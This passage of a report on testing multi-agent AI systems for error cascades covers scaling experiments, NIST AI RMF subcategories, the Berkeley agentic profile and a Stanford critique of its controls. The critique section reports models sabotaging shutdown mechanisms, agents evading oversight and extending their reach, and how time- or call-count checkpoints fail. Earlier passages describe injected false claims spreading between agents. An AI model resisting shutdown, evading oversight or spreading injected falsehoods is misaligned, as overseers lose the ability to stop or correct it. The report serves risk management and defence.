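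Later work also found problems that grew with the number of agents. Meiklejohn summarises *Silo-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,620 experiments in which coordination overhead rose with the number of agents until it cancelled the benefit of working in parallel. In Jamshidi's *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), agents discussed factual questions while an attack introduced false claims. As the number of agents rose from three to twelve, the share of claims that were false rose from 9.4% to 15.7%, and the reported reproduction number rose from 0.89 to 1.31.

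Jamshidi reports almost the same increase in the reproduction number, from 0.78 to 1.32, when the discussion went from one round to ten. A limit on rounds may therefore matter as much as a limit on agents. But the values are hard to interpret because the paper gives a reproduction number of 0.34 for a single agent, which has no other agents to mislead. The measure therefore cannot be a simple count of further agents that fail. The paper is also a preprint by one author. The upward trend is useful evidence, but crossing 1 does not mean what it does in the simple model.

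Some added agents catch errors instead of spreading them. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), three models read official web pages about chemicals and voted on which hazard warnings applied. For chemicals with several warnings, the models alone failed in 0 of 70, 7 of 69 and 30 of 70 runs, and the vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting protected the system against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The step that counts the votes can also fail, and the researchers calculate that a 5% failure rate in that step would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

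The experiments by Kim and colleagues, Jamshidi, and Niu and colleagues used at most twelve language-model agents. Their results give a company good reason to expect trouble as it adds agents, but they don't show whether its own system would be safe with fifty.

### Approving a size

A company can find out how adding agents changes a cascade by testing at several sizes before it expands. A shop, for example, might run its refund system with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, injecting the same faults each time and using as many human reviewers as it will actually have. At each size, it would record how many agents receive a faulty message, how many act on it and how far the fault finally spreads. It would also record waiting times and the share of actions that people check.

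Suppose 80 of 400 recipients act on the faulty message at every system size, but each message reaches more recipients as the system grows. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Agents | Recipients per message | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 (0.33 to 0.48) |
| 10 | 3 | 0.6 (0.49 to 0.73) |
| 20 | 4 | 0.8 (0.65 to 0.97) |
| 40 | 6 | 1.2 (0.98 to 1.45) |

At 20 agents, the whole range for the reproduction number lies below 1, but the shop still needs a margin. Near 1, a small change in the number has a large effect on the formula's average cascade, which could be anywhere from three agents to more than the 20 in the system. If the shop decides before the test that the top of the range must not exceed 0.75, which corresponds to an average cascade of four agents, it can approve 10 agents. To get to 20, it could send messages only to the agents that need them, or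 add a check that lowers *q*, and then test again.

The ranges are also too narrow if the recipients do not respond independently. If the four recipients of a message always respond alike, 400 responses amount to 100 independent observations, and the range at 20 agents widens to 0.53 to 1.16. Tunctürk and colleagues had a similar problem because their 270 runs covered only nine chemicals. When they counted chemicals instead of runs, the upper estimate of the best model's failure rate rose from 3.6% to 33.5%.

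The limit should be the largest size that passed, even if the trend suggests that a larger one would pass too. A team that had tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with three, five and seven agents would have seen it improve each time and might have expected the same at nine. Predictions can still help a team choose which sizes to test. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent as a practical default for their method of predicting how errors spread. Across ten kinds of task, the correlation between predicted and measured rankings was between 0.50 and 0.93. The average error was between 0.02 and 0.49, and an error at the top of that range could easily put a system on the wrong side of its limit.

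Running forty language-model agents hundreds of times is expensive, so the team can test part of the problem more cheaply by replacing most of them with simple programs that send realistic numbers of requests. These stand-ins can show whether the database can handle the traffic and whether retries overload it, but not whether an agent would act on a false message. The team therefore still needs some full runs at the size it wants to approve.

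The approval should also state how many copies of the system may run at once. Twenty copies of a three-agent refund system may never exchange a message, but they share the order database, the model provider's usage limits and perhaps a memory store. A team that tested one copy at a time has no evidence about what happens when all twenty retry together or read the same corrupt entry.

The shop then has limits on the number of agents, simultaneous runs and recipients per message. It should re-test before it exceeds any of them. Software should enforce the limits because some agents can start others. Otherwise, the system could grow past its tested size on a busy day without anyone deciding to expand it.

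OWASP advises reassessing a system after adding agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest varying the number of agents in a simulation, but neither gives a figure. Other guidance may set a numerical threshold for a new test, but one number would not suit every system, since fifty agents that each write to one recipient may be safer than ten that all write to one another. A threshold set at the largest size a company has already tested is easier to defend.

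### Connections that join separate groups

A system can grow without new agents when existing ones are connected. Reid and colleagues expect this to happen gradually in companies, because business units automate their own work separately and later find that their agents need to exchange information.

Suppose a company has tested two separate groups of 25 agents, and a serious fault in either group affects all 25 of its agents. The company then connects one agent in the first group to one in the second. If a fault crosses the connection 20% of the time, the average number of agents affected by a serious fault in the first group rises from 25 to 30, and the worst case doubles to 50. With ten such connections that carry the fault independently, the fault has an 89% chance of crossing at least one, and the average rises to about 47. The company still has 50 agents, so a limit on their number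 would not have triggered a new test.

A connection within one group can matter just as much if it closes a loop. In a one-way chain, an error stops when it reaches the last agent. If that agent starts sending its results back to the first, the error can go round again, and each pass may make it look better supported.

The company should therefore re-test before it adds any connection that joins separate groups or creates a loop, and inject faults on both sides of that connection. It should also look for indirect connections. Two groups that never exchange messages become connected when they start writing to the same customer record, and a diagram that shows only messages will miss that link. The logs may also show unplanned connections, as they did in OpenAI's test.

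## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the agent profiles built on it

Once a team has tested its agents and chosen its re-test triggers, it still has to fit this work into its company's general risk management. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, provides a common set of headings for doing so. NIST released the Framework on 26 January 2023, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Use of the Framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to run tests.

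The central part, which is also available separately as NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions:

- Govern sets up the policies, roles and accountability for managing AI risk.
- Map establishes what the system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm.
- Measure analyses, tests and tracks the risks that Map has found.
- Manage decides what to do about those risks and plans for incidents.

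The functions contain 72 numbered subcategories, each describing a result a company should achieve. NIST says companies may select the subcategories that suit them rather than treat the list as a checklist. They may also take the functions in any order, though NIST expects most to start with Map after setting up Govern.

### One outdated price, from Map to Govern

The online shop's refund system can show where a cascade test fits, starting with the fault in which an outdated price led to 81 wrong payments in 100 runs.

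In Map, the shop lists the system's components, including those it buys from others, such as the language model and the payment service. It also estimates the likelihood and size of each harm. Suppose its logs show that one lookup in 200 returns an old price. At 2,000 requests a day, that is ten old prices a day. If 81% of them lead to a wrong refund, the shop pays about 240 wrong refunds a month. At an average loss of $15 each, they cost it about $3,600 a month. Map also includes the shop's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept to achieve its aims. The shop decides to accept 20 wrong refunds a month from this fault.

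The Map subcategories don't specifically require a diagram of which component feeds which. A list of the planner, worker, checker and database would cover "all components", but would not show that the checker gets its prices from the worker. The shop has to add the connections itself, because they determine where the error can spread.

In Measure, the shop gives the checker its own access to current prices and injects the fault again. Three of 100 runs now end in a wrong payment. That suggests about nine a month, well within the tolerance. But NIST wants test results to come with measures of uncertainty, and three failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.5%, or about 26 a month, so the test is too small to show that the shop is within its tolerance. If the shop had planned 300 runs with different requests and seen nine wrong payments, the upper limit would be about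 17 a month, and it could reasonably claim to be within its tolerance.

Manage covers the decision to deploy and the plan for what happens if something goes wrong. NIST lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to a serious risk. Giving the checker access to current prices mitigates the risk. The shop could transfer some of the loss to the database supplier by contract, or avoid the risk by sending every refund on a recently repriced item to a person. The shop accepts and documents whatever risk remains. It also needs a way to switch the system off and a person responsible for doing so.

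Under Govern, the company assigns people to maintain the test and watch the rate of outdated prices, and its executives take responsibility for the decision to deploy. If that rate doubles to one in 100, the upper limit also doubles, to about 34 wrong refunds a month, and the system no longer meets the tolerance even though no agent has changed. The person who watches the database therefore needs to know that the rate of outdated prices was part of the case for release.

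Govern also covers suppliers. Its subcategory 6.2 deals with contingency plans for failures in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties. A table on NIST's site matches the framework's subcategories with parts of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and pairs Govern 6.2 with the standard's items on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers. A company that simulates an outage at its model provider could file the results under both, although the pairing does not prove that the test is good enough for either.

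### What five of the sentences require

The wording matters when a company claims to follow the Framework, because some sentences require a good result and others require only an assessment. The table lists the five subcategories most relevant to a cascade test.

| Subcategory | What the text asks for | What the shop could show | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Planned monitoring and review, "including determining the frequency of periodic review" | A named owner and the date of the next review | Whether the review includes a new test |
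| Measure 2.5 | A system that "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable", with the limits of that finding documented | The 300 runs, and a list of differences between the test and live use | How many runs are enough |
| Measure 2.6 | Regular safety evaluation, remaining risk within the tolerance, and a system that "can fail safely" | At most 17 wrong refunds a month against a limit of 20, and doubtful cases that go to a person | Which harms count as safety risks |
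| Measure 2.7 | Security and resilience that "are evaluated and documented" | How long the system takes to recover from a database outage | Whether a poor result matters |
| Manage 1.1 | A decision on "whether its development or deployment should proceed" | A signed decision that cites the test results | Which results would rule out release |

Measure 2.6 is much stricter than Measure 2.7. Under 2.6, a company has to demonstrate that its system is safe. Under 2.7, it could find that one lost message brings down all its agents, record this and still comply. Cascades could fall under either measure. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions, and a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected adverse events. A company that regards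 wrong refunds as a loss of property would apply 2.6, while another could decide that money is not a safety matter and apply only 2.7. It is safer to hold every cascade test to 2.6, whatever kind of harm the cascade could cause.

The frequency in Govern 1.5 applies to reviews of the risk management process and its outcomes, not to tests. A committee that meets once a year to read the previous year's results has a review frequency, even if nobody has injected a fault since launch. On testing, the Core's text on Measure states only that companies should test AI systems before deployment and "regularly" afterwards.

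Manage 1.1 is also weaker than a release gate. It requires a decision but does not link that decision to a test, so a company that deploys after a failed simulation can still satisfy it. The full document adds that where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent significant harm, development and deployment should stop safely until the company can manage them. For lesser risks, the company decides according to its own risk tolerance.

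### What the text says about cascades, simulation and intervals

The Core does not mention cascades or simulation, and it sets no fixed intervals. A reader has to infer all three from broader terms such as "resilience", "conditions similar to deployment" and "regularly". The full document does mention simulation in its discussion of safety, where NIST lists "rigorous simulation and in-domain testing" among practical approaches, together with real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down.

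The Playbook, an online companion with voluntary suggestions for each subcategory, comes closer to the tests described so far. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's page on the third function, recommends simulations before any testing in production. It also suggests testing under heavy load and under conditions like those of past incidents or near misses, and using chaos engineering to see how a system responds to extreme conditions. For the shop, a near miss might be a wrong refund that a clerk noticed by luck, which would then become a permanent scenario in the suite.

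The same page also covers how errors spread, though not between agents in particular. According to its guidance on Measure 2.5, a company that lacks proper validation may fail to detect error propagation and its effects on "other interconnected systems". NIST also suggests that when a live system's results differ from its test results, the company should consider whether errors are propagating or feeding back on themselves. If the shop's simulation produced wrong refunds in 3% of faulted cases and the live system produces them in 10%, the cause may lie in another agent or in a loop that the simulation lacked.

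NIST also points out that classical measures average across test cases, and that looking for pockets of serious failures can make risk management more reliable. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, the average failure rate hid the flat system's large advantage over the other two. A company that reported only the average would have satisfied much of the Framework's wording but missed the most useful result.

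The Playbook suggests that a company document how often it should check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable, but it does not recommend a specific interval.

| Subject | The Core | The full document or the Playbook | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades | Not named | Error propagation, interconnected systems, feedback loops | Which handoffs to test |
| Simulation | Not named | Simulation before production testing, chaos engineering | Whether to run the real agents, and how often |
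| Re-test interval | "Regularly" | A prompt to choose an appropriate interval | The number of days |
| Changes that start a new test | Change management, as part of monitoring after deployment | Changed operating conditions and drift as reasons to reassess the metrics | Whether a new prompt, model or agent counts |
| Pass mark | The company's own risk tolerance | Acceptable limits that the company defines | The figure |

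The most specific advice is therefore in the optional companion to a voluntary framework. A buyer learns very little about cascades from a supplier's statement that its agents "align with NIST", and should ask which faults the supplier injected, how many runs it made and what happened in them.

### When a multi-agent system is only a list of agents

NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Both the shop's worker and the whole refund system fit that definition. A company can therefore list three agents in its inventory as three AI systems and validate each one without ever testing a handoff, and each entry would still look complete. To avoid this, the company has to give the whole system a separate entry, as PwC also proposes.

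The advice on priorities could also mislead a hurried reader. NIST suggests that a company may give lower initial priority to systems that interact only with other computers and have learned from non-sensitive data. The worker in the refund system calculates how much the shop pays out, but it exchanges messages only with the planner and the checker. A risk team might therefore rank it below a chatbot that answers customers' questions about opening hours. The manufacturer's procurement agent, which also dealt mostly with other software, might be ranked low for the same reason.

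NIST does warn that such systems can have downstream effects and still need regular assessment. A better way to set priorities in a multi-agent system is to trace each agent's output to the first action that costs money or that the company cannot reverse. The fewer checks along the way, the higher the agent's priority should be.

### Where the revision stands

NIST has not yet replaced version 1.0 of the Framework. In August 2026, NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. NIST will update the Playbook only after it updates the Framework. In the original text, NIST promised a formal review by 2028.

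Part of the revision is political. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That will probably affect the subcategories on diverse teams. The five sentences in the table above don't mention these subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to expect those sentences to change, though a wider revision could still change them.

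NIST also adapts the Framework through profiles, which apply its functions to a particular sector, technology or use. It published a profile for generative AI in July 2024. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. That profile is meant to point operators towards specific risk management practices, but the note is an early outline, so operators cannot yet test their systems against it.

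A company that cites the Framework in its records should include the version number. It should also write its cascade tests so that they make sense without the subcategory labels. Then, if a revision renumbers Measure 2.6, the company should only have to change a heading.

### What Berkeley adds for systems of agents

The Framework prescribes no template for profiles, so organisations outside NIST can write their own. In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, by Madkour, Newman and colleagues. The profile is not binding, because a university centre cannot compel companies and the framework it extends is voluntary. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, describes the profile's provisions in detail, but often reports that the profile "requires" or "mandates"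 something.

The profile explicitly covers risks from interactions between agents, which the Core leaves readers to infer. It describes cascading effects, in which one agent's mistaken output becomes another's input, and compares malicious prompts that pass between agents to computer worms. It also states that an agent that is safe alone may contribute to harm when it interacts with others. PPC Land reports that red teams should therefore prioritize the complex, multi-stage effects of these interactions instead of examining each agent in isolation.

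In one of its tests, the team divides a task into portions, has individual agents do them separately, and compares the results with those of the full system. Suppose the planner, the worker and the checker are each right on 95% of their own portions. If their errors are independent and no agent repairs another's, the full system should be right about 86% of the time. If it is right in only 78% of 400 runs, a figure that chance could shift by about four points either way, the separate tests missed something that happens between the agents. A message may lose information on the way, or the separate tests may have used cleaner inputs than the agents give one another.

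This comparison is an easy first step because it needs no injected fault, but it can hide poor handoffs. If a later agent repairs many errors, the whole system may still reach 86%, and the weakness will appear only when that agent changes, so the team still needs to trace individual runs.

The profile also recommends testing under degraded conditions. According to PPC Land, these include partial system failures, limited resources, deadlines and sudden changes in the environment. Most of these faults tend to be easy to notice, so a company that uses the list should add altered and incomplete messages, which are harder to detect.

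Finally, the team should compare current performance with past performance to detect deterioration. This requires repeating tests under the same conditions, so the team has to keep the old scenarios when it adds new ones. How often to repeat the tests is a separate decision.

The profile ties some controls to an agent's autonomy, which it divides into six levels, from L0, where a person controls the agent directly, to L5, where the user only observes. At L4 and L5, companies should have emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions that depend on the agent's role. This threshold does not depend on the number of agents, so a refund system that grows from five agents to fifty without gaining autonomy stays at the same level. The company has to add a separate limit on size.

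According to PPC Land, the profile acknowledges that many methods for measuring agent risks are immature, particularly for behaviour that emerges from interaction. It also acknowledges that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and that competition may lead companies to spend too little on it.

### The objection that the controls assume cooperative agents

*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for agent risk, but argues that the profile's controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The profile warns that agents can evade oversight, resist shutdown and extend their own reach, yet the post says many of the profile's controls work only if agents act in separate steps that people can review.

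The post first criticizes human checkpoints, which the profile suggests triggering when an agent has run unsupervised for a certain time, made a certain number of calls to other software or asked for something outside its scope. If the shop sets a checkpoint at 20 calls and the refund goes out on the sixth, the run ends before anybody looks at it. The post instead recommends controls that act beforehand, such as a person's approval before any action above a set level of risk.

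An approval gate on the payment would stop that refund, but it takes reviewers' time. If a reviewer can handle 160 refunds a day, handling 2,000 in a day would take 13 reviewers. The shop could require approval only above $100. If 4% of refunds exceed that amount, one reviewer could handle them in half a day. This would reduce the largest losses, but frequent smaller ones, such as a $40 refund paid as $80, would pass without review and be left to the checker.

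The second objection, made in Stanford Law School's post, is that the profile does not explain how a shutdown mechanism would keep working against an agent that optimises around it. The profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, and it recommends safeguards against such sabotage. The problem is worse with several agents, because, as the post points out, stopping one agent does not stop the agents to which it has already delegated work.

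A cascade simulation can test this. The shop would let the planner hand out refunds, stop it halfway and count the payments that follow. If 20 workers each hold three refunds at that moment, as many as 60 payments could still go out after the screen shows that the system has stopped. The shop could require that no payments go out more than ten seconds after the stop. A good result would show that the stop reaches every agent, but not that it would work against agents that resist it. To cover that case, the payment tool itself should refuse all requests once someone has pressed the stop button, so that blocking payments doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation.

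The third objection is that the profile relies on permissions fixed in advance, although agents choose tools and delegate tasks as they work. The post proposes comparing each intended action with the approved ones in a dry run, and blocking any that do not match. This would catch a worker that tries to use a tool it has no permission to use, but not the outdated price, because paying a refund is an approved action and only the amount is wrong.

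The criticism is fair about checkpoints that count time or calls and about delegated tasks, but it is too sweeping as a description of the whole profile. PPC Land reports that the profile also recommends checking an agent's plans before it acts on them, requiring human approval before agents communicate externally, and treating agents as untrusted where their reasoning is not transparent enough. Those controls also act in advance. The post promotes its author's catalogue of 48 controls but gives no test results to show that they work better.

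Both documents consist mainly of lists of controls, and a company cannot tell from a list whether a control would stop its own agents. The company can test this by injecting the same fault with the Berkeley checkpoint, with the approval gate and with neither, then comparing the wrong payments that result. The stricter control may be justified for payments but not for address corrections.

### Flexible guidance or fixed thresholds

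NIST describes the Framework as "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive". It deliberately leaves companies to set their own risk tolerance, including any numerical limits, because acceptable risk depends on the use, the organisation and the law. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk can waste resources that a company needs elsewhere.

The experiments give this position some support. The share of failures that were silent varied widely between faults, so a rule such as "no more than 10% of failures may be silent" would mean little without an agreed list of faults. A company could pass by testing only with withheld messages, never with altered ones. Amazon's monthly minimum would be too infrequent for some systems and wasteful for others. NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify metrics in general, and that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk.

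However, a company that sets its own limits can choose them to fit its results. The Core's functions can be taken in any order, so the shop could run its tests first, find 26 wrong refunds a month and then document a tolerance of 30. Two shops could also both tell customers that they test regularly and that their risk is acceptable, even if one tests every ten days and accepts 20 wrong refunds a month while the other tests once a year and accepts 500. The second shop would also have lower costs, which matters if competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, as the Berkeley profile predicts.

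The Framework allows for fixed thresholds set by other bodies. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's existing rules on risk criteria and tolerance, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves only where no such guidelines exist. A payments regulator could therefore set a maximum rate of wrong payments without any change to the Framework. The regulator would also know the harm from wrong payments far better than NIST, whose Framework also covers hospitals and hiring.

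The evidence supports general guidance that requires each company to commit to its own figures before it sees the results, but it does not yet support a universal pass mark or test interval. The shop would record the faults it will inject, the number of runs, the most wrong refunds it will accept, the largest number of agents it will deploy and the date of the next test. If it later raised the limit from 20 to 30, it would have to record when and who approved the change. Companies could still choose their own numbers, but a buyer or an auditor could see whether the shop had chosen them before or after the test.
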